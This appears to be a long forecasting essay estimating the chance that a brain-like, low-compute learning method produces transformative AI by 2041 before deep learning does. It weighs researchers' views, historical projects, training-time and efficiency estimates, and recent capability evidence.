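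Researchers could also have tried to match a mouse before they could afford the computation in a human lifetime. A mouse has roughly a thousandth as many neurons as a person. If its brain needs a thousandth of the computation, a year of mouse learning takes about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, which cost around $300 in 2020. Researchers could have run thousands of experiments at that price. A program that learned about the world as well as a mouse does would have attracted enormous interest, but nobody has produced one. The price of computation therefore explains only part of the failure, and a lack of understanding probably explains more.

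### Two projects with large promises

Two well-known, generously funded projects set out to reach human-like intelligence without deep learning, or at least to simulate the brain. We can compare their stated aims with what happened.

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984. He wanted to give a computer common sense by having people write it down as logical rules, until the program knew enough to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that this would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017, Cyc had about 24.5 million rules and had taken more than 1,000 person-years. It found some commercial uses but never became the independent learner that Lenat had planned. About a hundred times the expected number of rules was not enough, so he had probably misjudged the problem itself as well as the amount of work.

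The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the bid, had said in 2009 that researchers could simulate a human brain within a decade. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's direction and management. The project replaced its leadership and moved towards building databases and computing tools for other researchers. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. By then it had produced a detailed atlas of the brain but had not simulated a whole human brain.

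We can't estimate a failure rate from these two cases, because people remember them for failing so publicly. The Human Genome Project, another huge effort with a deadline, finished early, but its scientists already knew how to read DNA and mainly had to do it faster and more cheaply. Lenat and Markram needed an understanding of intelligence, or of the brain, that nobody had. Flourish, which reportedly expects to find the brain's core algorithm by 2031, is in the same position, so its date deserves little weight.

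Deep learning shows why a poor record can mislead forecasters. In 2011 it was still an unfashionable field whose main ideas were decades old, and a forecaster who judged it by its past promises would have missed its later success. Unlike Cyc, though, it had already shown that one general method could learn tasks as different as reading postcodes and recognising speech.

### What experts expect

The best-known survey on whether AI needs a new approach comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) asked AI researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. Of those who answered, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About 475 people took part, and 67% of them worked in universities and 19% in companies.

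The survey question was about scaling, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" while expecting AGI to come from deep learning with better training signals or a new kind of memory. News coverage, such as Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, made the answers sound like a judgment on deep learning as a whole. The question also gave no date, so the answers don't show whether respondents expected the missing ideas to arrive by 2041. They answered before the advances of 2026, which might have changed some of their minds.

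According to The Decoder, 60% of the survey's respondents thought that human-like reasoning would require at least half of the methods to be symbolic, that is, to work with explicit rules or programs. Many researchers therefore seem to expect something more than a larger neural network. They may not expect training runs to be small, though, since the best current systems that write programs get their ability from a language model and its enormous training run.

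Prominent critics of language models also disagree about how much has to change. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may still be a form of deep learning, while Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. None of these views is a prediction that a method needing little compute will replace deep learning.

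In 2025 Byrnes guessed that the next paradigm would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050, while stressing that neither he nor anyone else knows. If he spread his probability evenly over that range, a little over half would fall before the end of 2041. But he also believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, however much developers improve them, and few AI safety researchers agree. Someone who doubts that belief should give his scenario a much lower probability.

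Individual forecasts of this kind can be unstable. Abram, who defended short timelines against Tsvi, admitted that recent conversations had strongly influenced the forecast. Abram's median date for superintelligence was decades away after talking to Tsvi, but less than ten years away after talking to people who expected rapid progress.

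## Estimating the delay and the scale between discovery and transformative use

A new learning method could appear before 2041 and still come too late, because the fourth test requires a working transformative system by then. If building the system takes five years, somebody has to find the method by 2036. The method might also need a data centre when it first succeeds, even if it will eventually run on a few graphics cards. In that case, only a handful of companies could be the first to make it work.

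### Building the tools

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes gave a probability above about 25% that it would take less than ten years to get from understanding a brain-like learning algorithm to having industrial systems that could train it all the way to transformative AI. He expected developing the tools to take three to six of those years. Deep learning depends on software libraries, specialised chips, teaching materials and trained engineers, and a very different algorithm would need new versions of some of these.

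Byrnes based this estimate on the history of deep learning. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous, won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Google released TensorFlow, a library for building neural networks, in 2015. A rival library, PyTorch, and Google's first chip for neural networks followed in 2016. By 2019, seven years after AlexNet's win, OpenAI had trained GPT-2, which had more than a billion parameters. Byrnes shortened the seven-year figure because much of what developed in that time would carry over, including servers full of graphics cards, engineers who can split a computation across them, and investors who will spend millions on a single model.

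The analogy's weak point is that it stops at GPT-2, which wrote fairly fluent text but was not transformative. The seven years are therefore the time it took to build tools and train a large model with them. They apply to a brain-like learner only if, as Byrnes assumes, the algorithm is already good enough and just needs engineering.

Scott Alexander argues for a shorter delay in Astral Codex Ten. Five years passed between the transformer in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. If somebody invented a new paradigm in 2030, a leading company could give it enough computing power for a brain-sized model almost immediately. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about fourfold annual growth in the computation used to train notable models, which comes to more than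 1,000-fold over five years. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever similarly calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

Scaling accounted for only part of the delay. Alexander's list of landmarks includes a separate discovery in 2022, the use of human ratings to turn a language model into a helpful chatbot. His argument also requires a company willing to bet on the new method, and he expects leading companies to avoid that risk as long as language models keep improving. A cheap method would depend less on those companies, since a university could pay for a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

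Byrnes now expects the last stage to be very quick. In 2025 he guessed that a new paradigm would far surpass people in nearly every field zero to two years after still seeming irrelevant to AGI, and he gave much the same range in 2026. He thought this stage might take no more than 30 person-years of research, and might even happen within a single training run.

Byrnes measures this estimate from a later point than his "under ten years", so the two differ less than they seem to. The 2021 estimate starts when somebody understands the algorithm, and the newer one starts when the algorithm first does something impressive that language models can't. Byrnes expects engineers to have made it fast by then, during a period when hardly anyone outside the field is paying attention. The fourth test depends on the whole period, including this obscure part. Still, AI can now write much of the software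 that engineers wrote by hand in the 2010s, so the tools should take less time to build than he allowed in 2021.

### How long training would take

Byrnes based his estimate of training time on AlphaStar, which, by his figures, DeepMind trained in 14 days using 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days. A human lifetime of learning lasts 10^9 seconds, so to fit it into 140 days, the program would have to go through about 80 seconds of experience in each second of training.

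Larger systems now exist. The table compares AlphaStar's system with a hypothetical one that could complete Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

| Training FLOP | AlphaStar's system | Hypothetical system |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 14 days | 30 minutes |
| 10^24 | 140 days | 5 hours |
| 10^25 | 4 years | 2 days |
| 10^27 | 380 years | 200 days |

The shortest times are unrealistic because they assume engineers can divide the work perfectly among the chips. To go through a lifetime in five hours, a single learner would have to run about 58,000 times faster than a person. Each moment of its experience depends on what it did and learned just before, so adding chips helps only up to a point.

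Communication between the chips sets one limit. AI Impacts compared signals in the brain with data traffic in supercomputers, and its results imply that the best machines of 2015 would have run a brain somewhat slower than real time. Byrnes thought this too pessimistic, because the comparison assumes that signals travel between random points, whereas most connections in the brain are short. If 400 chips shared the work, each would handle a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres across, and most signals would never leave their chip. He calculated that traffic between chips would be roughly 1,000 times lower than the comparison suggests, though he warned that he was no expert on this.

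His simpler argument is that chips work about ten million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up its work, they could still run it at 100 times human speed. A 32-year lifetime would then take about four months.

### Whether copies can share experience

Deep learning avoids much of this problem by learning from many examples at once. Thousands of copies of AlphaStar could play at the same time because gradient descent can average the changes from their games. This might not work for a brain-like learner. Suppose researchers make ten copies of a program with the abilities of an eight-year-old and give each copy a different hour of experience. If they can merge what the copies learned, they get ten hours of learning in one hour. But if each copy has formed its own new concepts and stored them in its own way, there may be no sensible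 way to average them, which would leave each copy with only its own hour of learning.

Without merging, the only way to save time is to run one learner faster. At ten times human speed, a lifetime takes about three years, which is tolerable. At human speed, even a learner that needed only 16 years would not finish by 2041 if its training began today.

Training would have to run at human speed if the experience came from the physical world, because gravity and the limits of its motors keep a robot from picking up a cup a thousand times faster. Byrnes considered a program that needed tens of thousands of hours of handling objects and talking to people. For one robot, 30,000 hours would take nearly three and a half years without a break. A hundred robots could collect the same amount of experience in under two weeks, but only if the program could merge it.

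Byrnes thinks this case very unlikely. He expects videos, books and simulations to be enough for most of the training, with a little real-world practice at the end. As evidence, he points out that people adapt to virtual reality within hours after a lifetime in the real world. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a simulation leaves out most of the real world's details, so moving from reality to a simulation should be easier than the reverse.

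Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines a related objection to rapid progress in AI generally, that developers would need years or decades to record millions of examples of people doing every job. It concludes that slow data collection would delay progress but not stop it. The objection should be weaker still for a program that learns a job from as little experience as a person does.

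In 2021 Byrnes thought training would plausibly add less than five years. He now expects a run to take a couple of weeks, which would require the system to gain experience about 800 times faster than a person or to merge the experience of many copies. Nobody has seen the algorithm, so neither is certain to work, and a few months to two years seems a safer guess.

Together with the time for tools, this makes a delay of three to seven years seem most likely for a method that learns as people do. A method that needed further discoveries would take longer. The delay lowers the forecast because the discovery has to come earlier. Applying Lindy's Law to backpropagation gave a 27% chance of a new paradigm within fifteen years, but the chance falls to 20% if the discovery has to come five years earlier, and to 11% if it has to come ten years earlier.

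### Why the first success might be large

Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o write programs for ARC puzzles, argued in reply to Byrnes that the first system built with a more efficient method could still be large. He expects the first version of any new paradigm to be poor and to need perhaps 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime. Improving it would take years, but companies with large data centres could use it before then.

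Suppose the finished method will need 10^24 FLOP and the first version needs 10^27, about twice Grok 4's training run. A leading company could train the first version straight away. If researchers then tripled its efficiency every year, the requirement would fall to 10^24 in a little over six years. The company would have had a transformative system throughout that time.

Greenblatt also expects developers to combine an early version with language models, because this would make it useful sooner. The hybrid would fail the third test if its language model came from a giant training run.

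Byrnes replies that the central algorithm might work almost at once. He compares it to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled player, but very little more to get it far above any human. He also can't think of a missing piece that would keep a brain-like program from superintelligence for years yet still let it do something impressive.

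Greenblatt reads the history of Go differently. He estimates that a program needs 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled to strongly superhuman, and notes that programs took many years to cross the human range. Byrnes answers that those earlier programs correspond to today's language models and AlphaGo to the new paradigm. Greenblatt replies that, on that analogy, language models would first automate a large share of human work, and their successor would then overtake people by using enormous computing power. That scenario is very different from one in which a small team surprises the world with a few graphics cards.

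Their readers disagreed about whether half of the brain's algorithm would be useful. One argued that evolution works in small steps that each have to help, so the algorithm must consist of many individually useful parts. Another pointed out that researchers may not copy the parts in the order they evolved. Someone who copied a modern steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place.

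Gradual improvement is less likely to mean a gradual arrival of transformative AI because data centres already exist. If a university group trained a promising program with 10^24 FLOP, a company could repeat the experiment with 300 times as much computation within months, using machines it already owned. The largest improvement Greenblatt thinks necessary could therefore happen very quickly, though it would require a data centre.

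### What efficiency gains in deep learning suggest

Deep learning offers some evidence on how inefficient first versions are. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have made training at most about ten times as efficient. Fitting the program to its hardware can add perhaps another factor of 20 if the original code was careless. Together, these mean the first version needs about 200 times as much computer time as the mature one, which is less than Greenblatt's 1,000 but still a lot. If a method ends up needing 10^24 FLOP, its first version would take as much computer time as a well-written run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

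Byrnes also checked his estimate against a real case. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and a small modern program called nanochat matches it for $73. He suggests that this 600-fold saving comes from a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 8 for better data, 5 for better algorithms and 2.5 for better-fitted code. The algorithms and code together account for a factor of only 12.5. He concludes that people get close to the best version of a method quite soon, which supports his view that a new paradigm would mature quickly. He calls this kind of analogy weak evidence and says he has never trained a language model.

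His estimate draws on the work of Gundlach and colleagues, who investigated an earlier claim that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations in small models, most saved less than half of the computation each, and all of them together made training only 7.9 times as efficient.

They then compared transformers with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical large budget in 2023, gives a gap of roughly 350 times. A second change also mattered more in larger runs. In 2022, researchers found that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they used, and correcting this reduced the computation needed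 by a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for about 1,300-fold of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic because it covers about five orders of magnitude, and argues that better data also explains much of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, reached a similar conclusion from a small test in which they updated the model design and the training text separately. The exact size of the gap is therefore doubtful, but the pattern is probably real, because the LSTM fell further behind within the range Gundlach and colleagues measured.

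If some improvements appear mainly at large scale, small experiments can miss them. A researcher comparing the two designs on a small budget would have seen a useful gain, but little sign that one of them would become dominant. Gundlach and colleagues add that an algorithm could even do worse than the alternatives in small tests and better in large ones. Nobody would discover its advantage without a large run.

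Small tests can also make a method look better than it is at large scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into changes to a network's parameters. The best ones trained models with 100 million parameters 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimizer did, but models with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

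A single good or bad result at a small size is therefore poor evidence about AXIOM, Monty and similar programs. A series of results at increasing sizes would be much more informative, but each step would cost more than the last. That favours the companies that own the computers, even when the idea comes from somebody else.

A genuinely brain-like learner might be an exception, because brains work well even when they are small. If researchers found the right principle, they ought to see it work in a cheap experiment at the scale of a mouse's brain, long before they needed a data centre.

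### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known argument for expecting the most successful AI methods to use large amounts of computation. It looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that can use more and more computation end up far ahead of methods that rely on human knowledge. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but the benefit levels off and the added complexity hinders further progress.

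Sutton gives examples from four fields. Many chess researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves. Go programs followed the same course 20 years later, but also learned from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained facts about words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

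Sutton's argument counts strongly against designs whose ability comes from knowledge and assumptions that people build in. Cyc is the clearest case. Sutton also warns researchers against building in ways to think about space and objects, which is close to what AXIOM and Monty do. AXIOM assumes that the world consists of simple moving objects, and Monty uses three-dimensional reference frames. Vicarious's CAPTCHA reader followed the pattern Sutton describes almost exactly, since it had an early lead on one task but no way to extend that success to the next.

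But Sutton objects to building in the contents of minds, not to copying how minds learn. He wants researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover those contents. The general learning algorithm that Byrnes attributes to the cortex would be one such method. Marblestone's proposal falls in between, since people would design many of the training signals by hand but the network would still learn the content. Convolutional networks show that an idea from the brain can be consistent with Sutton's argument, since he mentions convolution as one of the few assumptions that successful vision systems kept.

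The lesson is a generalisation from past cases, and a method that needed very little computation could be an exception. More probably, a good brain-like learner would also improve with more neurons, speed and experience. A company that could give it 100 times the necessary computation would have little reason to stop at the smallest run that worked. The first transformative run could therefore be much larger than the 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP that the method required, and still be thousands of times smaller than the runs in Cotra's neural-network estimates.

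## Judging whether deep learning gets there first

A new method has to arrive by 2041 and before deep learning produces transformative AI. If large neural networks transform the world in 2030, a brain-like learner invented in 2038 will be too late.

The effect on the forecast is easy to calculate if each route succeeds at a constant rate. Call the yearly rate n for the new method and d for deep learning. The probability that the new method arrives first, and within s years, is

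n/(n + d) × (1 − e^(−(n + d)s)).

The first part is the new method's share of the chances, and the second is the probability that at least one of the two arrives in time. The table covers fifteen years and uses a rate of 1% a year for the new method, chosen only as an illustration.

| Deep learning's yearly rate | Probability that deep learning would succeed within 15 years | Probability that the new method comes first |
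|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 5% | 53% | 10% |
| 10% | 78% | 7% |
| 20% | 95% | 5% |

The formula treats the two routes as independent, but they are not. Language models might help researchers find the new method, but work on language models also competes with it for money and people.

### Who expects language models to fall short

Several well-known researchers think language models will not lead to AGI, but most don't expect a low-compute method from outside deep learning to replace these models. Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes networks that would learn to predict how the world will change, but they would still do so by gradient descent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a hybrid of deep learning and symbolic methods, and François Chollet is working on one.

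| Critic | What would succeed instead | Would it pass the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | A learning algorithm like the brain's | Yes, if it works as cheaply as he expects |
| LeCun | Deep networks that model the world | No, because they are still deep learning |
| Marcus and Chollet | Neural networks combined with symbols or programs | Only if the neural part needs little training and does not do most of the learning |

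Only Steven Byrnes's view clearly supports the possibility of a new paradigm without large training runs. His standard for AGI is that a group of AIs could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He thinks language models will never do this, because their abilities come mainly from imitating what people have written. Most of their knowledge is in their parameters, which stay fixed after training, so anything new has to fit into the text they can read at one time. He accepts that a model might invent an important mathematical concept, but doubts that it could keep building on that concept for months. Training it on its own conclusions might help a little, but he expects it would also learn its mistakes and then make worse ones.

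In February 2026 Byrnes stopped predicting that language models would "plateau", noting that chess programs still get better at chess. He said he had meant that language models would never match people in certain respects, and admitted that their progress would probably have surprised him if he had made a forecast. This makes his position harder to test. For example, he claims that millions of language models, sealed off for thousands of years with no new data, would not develop science as people did. Nobody can run that experiment, but the test of founding a company is practical enough.

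Byrnes is less confident about the date than about the limits of language models. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he objected to a claim that AGI had less than a 0.1% chance of arriving within seven years if language models did not lead to it, but wrote that he would not have argued with "less than 20%". He added that somebody may have discovered the right paradigm ten years ago, since researchers have been developing many alternatives that nobody hears about because they can't yet do anything impressive.

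### What language models could do in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate it would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in late 2028.

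These tasks have answers that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models did worse when METR tried tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the new tests that models designed for AI systems useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is difficult when nobody can check the answers quickly. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to other work.

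Companies' own records suggest a shorter horizon as well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons that benchmark scores predict for particular models with data on how OpenAI and Google use those models internally. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons at work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about a year and a half. The more serious objection is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the predicted one between June and October, so the gap was widening.

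Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use ordinary tools, and people graded the results by the standard they apply to colleagues. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task, though Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although it is about equal to Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

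A report that is 82% right can still be unusable, so these results are evidence that language models cannot yet replace researchers. They are weaker evidence that the models never will, since the best score rose by 17 points between one version of Claude and the next. The models also tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. These faults are more relevant here because all three would hinder a search for a new paradigm.

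### What the Riemann proof shows about Byrnes's argument

Byrnes gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution might be fairly simple and still take a very long time to find. A proof appeared within a year and a half of his post.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had made progress on a related problem. Under the hypothesis, an infinite set of numbers called zeros all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician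 just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting and found the corresponding setting for the full problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For instance, in a calculation about numbers up to X, Claude proposed linking about √X copies of a construction called a theta lift, an idea Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians.

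The proof supports Byrnes's basic point. A solution existed all along, and neither a large reward nor 167 years of failure was good evidence against it. But the proof weakens his reply to an imagined critic, who says that companies would surely have solved the problem if they had spent billions of dollars on it. Byrnes answered "maybe", but not necessarily. Companies did spend billions, though mostly on language models in general, and one of those models helped to solve the problem. If finding a better learning algorithm is a similar kind of problem, we should expect somebody to find one sooner than the long history of failure implies.

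We can't yet tell from the proof whether the solution is simple. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge expected others to shorten the proof enormously, and within five days there was a 76,000-line version, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed by computer. That is still far from the elegant idea that Byrnes hopes to find in the brain, and even a 76,000-line learning algorithm might be hard to discover one piece at a time.

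*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the success will carry over to other fields. An exceptional mathematician guided the work. It also relied on Lean, a symbolic system, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written over many years. Business and biology have nothing equivalent. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little else. This comparison is too harsh, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and reports. Marcus also wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof, but Alpöge's account describes several.

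The proof is some evidence against Byrnes's view of language models, since it required a lot of new mathematics built on other new mathematics. It doesn't refute his view, because he had already made an exception for this kind of case. His example of how people create knowledge was that they invented mathematics without proof assistants such as Lean. A proof assistant catches the mistakes that he expects a model to build on, and it keeps a permanent record of what the model has established.

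### Whether AI could find the new method

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from the proof that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. A learning algorithm is easier to test than a business plan. Researchers could give each candidate algorithm 10 million words, as the BabyLM competition does, and measure what it learns. A language model could propose and test thousands of candidates this way at little cost. But small tests can mislead, and researchers can't use them to decide which of countless unfamiliar ideas to develop for a year before it shows any result.

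AI already seems to be speeding up research at the companies that build it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way.

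Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast had a median of about 2050, now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if each speed-up leads to another, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That is not her forecast, but it shows how much the prospects for deep learning have changed.

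Faster research helps a new paradigm only if some of it goes into looking for one. Suppose a new method has a 1% chance per year of producing transformative AI and deep learning has a 10% chance, which gives the new method a 7% chance of coming first. If AI doubles both rates, that chance rises to 9%. If AI doubles only deep learning's rate, it falls to 5%. At Anthropic, AI mostly speeds up deep learning, since the company uses Claude to build better versions of Claude.

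Byrnes doesn't expect language models to find the new paradigm by themselves. He thinks they will be useful the way Google and software libraries have been. Alternatively, language models might find it, but only once they are as good as the best human researchers. By then they could probably automate most of AI research, and soon much of the rest of science, so deep learning would have led to transformative AI first.

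In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated a perhaps 10% chance of a sudden advance, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI could fully automate AI research. He put the chance of such an advance at any time before AI became vastly superhuman at about 20%. On his figures, about half the chance of a sudden advance comes too late to beat deep learning. His estimates also include advances within deep learning.

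### When an expensive model finds a cheap algorithm

A language model might still make the discovery before it was transformative itself. Suppose that in 2030 such a model invented a learning rule that could train a transformative system with 10^24 FLOP. The new system would pass the third test, which concerns the computation needed to train that system. Training the language model would count as a research expense, like experiments and salaries.

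If a deep learning model finds the algorithm for transformative AI, it is reasonable to object that a giant training run was still necessary. Whether a compute-based forecast would then be right depends on the size of that run. The largest runs of 2025 were equivalent to about 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods, while Cotra's neural-network estimates centre on 10^32 and upwards. If a model trained with ten times the compute of the 2025 runs found the algorithm, the forecast would still be wrong, because transformative AI would have arrived after only about a thousandth of the expected computation. If the model needed 10^32 FLOP, the forecast date would be about right, and the model would probably be transformative itself.

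The discovery would also let more people build such a system. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading language model, but a run of 10^24 FLOP costs less than $1 million. People watching for large data centres would have had warning of the algorithm's inventor, but they would get no warning of anyone who copied it after it became public.

### Competition for money and researchers

Both of Chollet's reasons for saying that OpenAI delayed AGI are plausible. A young researcher who wants a high salary and plenty of computing power has good reason to work on language models, and a small group working on something else can no longer read about most of what the large companies have learned.

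But work on language models has also made other research easier. Byrnes mentions that people use JAX, a software library built for machine learning, for many calculations unrelated to deep learning. Tools for splitting work among many computers and monitoring long runs have also improved, and some would suit a new algorithm. Deep learning itself benefited from tools that other companies had developed to store and process large amounts of data. The boom has also made investors more willing to back alternatives such as Flourish, although these receive a tiny share of the total investment.

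The balance could change if language models stopped improving. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that the leading companies are content to scale for now, but would all turn to intensive research at once if scaling stopped working. They would have thousands of capable researchers and enormous computing power. A disappointment could also reduce the money available to everyone, as it did in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and late 1980s. Marcus already thinks that current AI doesn't make enough profit to justify what companies spend on it.

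Even a successful change of direction might come too late for 2041. If progress stalled in 2032 and a new method took three to seven years to develop after its discovery, the deadline for discovering it would fall between 2034 and 2038, leaving researchers two to six years to search. So language models probably hold back the alternatives while language models are still improving, and would help them most if that improvement stalled early.

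### How likely deep learning is to come first

In his 2025 reply to Byrnes, Greenblatt also estimated the chance that language models "basically scaled to AGI" and were the key paradigm, calling this "maybe like 65% likely conditional on AGI before 2035". By AGI he meant the full automation of AI research, and his estimate covered language models that developers had trained further by trial and error on practical tasks. He said his view was not well considered, but that he found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%.

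The remaining 35% covers LeCun's kind of deep learning, hybrids that contain a language model, and new paradigms that need large training runs, as well as methods from outside deep learning that need little computing power. The estimate applies only if AGI arrives before 2035. If it takes longer, the sceptics are more likely to be right about language models. Another commenter suggested judging this by 2030 to 2032, when the growth of computing power will have to slow and developers will run short of new text. If language models had not automated AI research by then, the commenter would take that as strong evidence that a new paradigm was necessary.

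The evidence since 2025 mostly favours deep learning. Models can do much longer tasks, have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and appear to be speeding up their own development. The best reason for doubt is their weakness at open-ended work, because transforming the economy requires a lot of it. Deep learning of some kind seems about 75% likely to produce transformative AI by 2041, though any estimate from 55% to 90% would be defensible. At 75%, competition from deep learning would roughly halve a new method's chances, from 14% to 7% in the illustration above.

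## Combining the estimates into one probability

A new method overturns a compute-anchored forecast only if four things happen. Their combined probability is a product in which each factor assumes that the earlier ones have come true:

P(found) × P(cheap, if found) × P(in use by 2041, if found and cheap) × P(first, if all of these).

"Found" means that by the end of 2041 somebody discovers a method outside deep learning that is good enough for transformative AI. "Cheap" means that training it doesn't require a run as large as the forecasts assume. "In use" means that people have built a working transformative system with it by the end of 2041, and "first" means that deep learning has not already produced one.

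The delay between discovery and use belongs only in the third factor. If someone requires a discovery by 2036 to leave five years for development, and then also lowers the third factor because development takes time, they have counted the delay twice.

### Three illustrative readers

The three readers in this table are hypothetical, and their numbers are not anyone's estimates. The weights show how much credence someone might give each reader's view.

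| | Sceptic | Middle reader | Convinced reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Cheap | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| In use by 2041 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| First | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.9% | 3.2% | 39.7% |
| Weight | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Contribution to the total | 0.45 points | 1.1 points | 6.0 points |

The contributions add up to about 7.5%.

The sceptic's 0.25 is close to the 27% chance that Lindy's Law gives of backpropagation being replaced within fifteen years. That figure is generous, because a replacement might not be enough for transformative AI. The sceptic's third factor, 0.4, corresponds to a delay of about ten years, which cuts the 27% to 11%.

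The fourth factor depends on when the new method would arrive. Suppose deep learning has a 75% chance of producing transformative AI by the end of 2041, at a constant yearly rate. Then the chance that it has not succeeded is 40% at the end of 2036 and 25% at the end of 2041. A new method would probably need most of the fifteen years, so 0.3 and 0.4 are both reasonable values for this factor.

The convinced reader shares most of Steven Byrnes's views. Multiplying this reader's first and third factors gives about a half, roughly what Byrnes's guess of 5 to 25 years implies. The 0.9 for coming first reflects his belief that language models will never become transformative AI.

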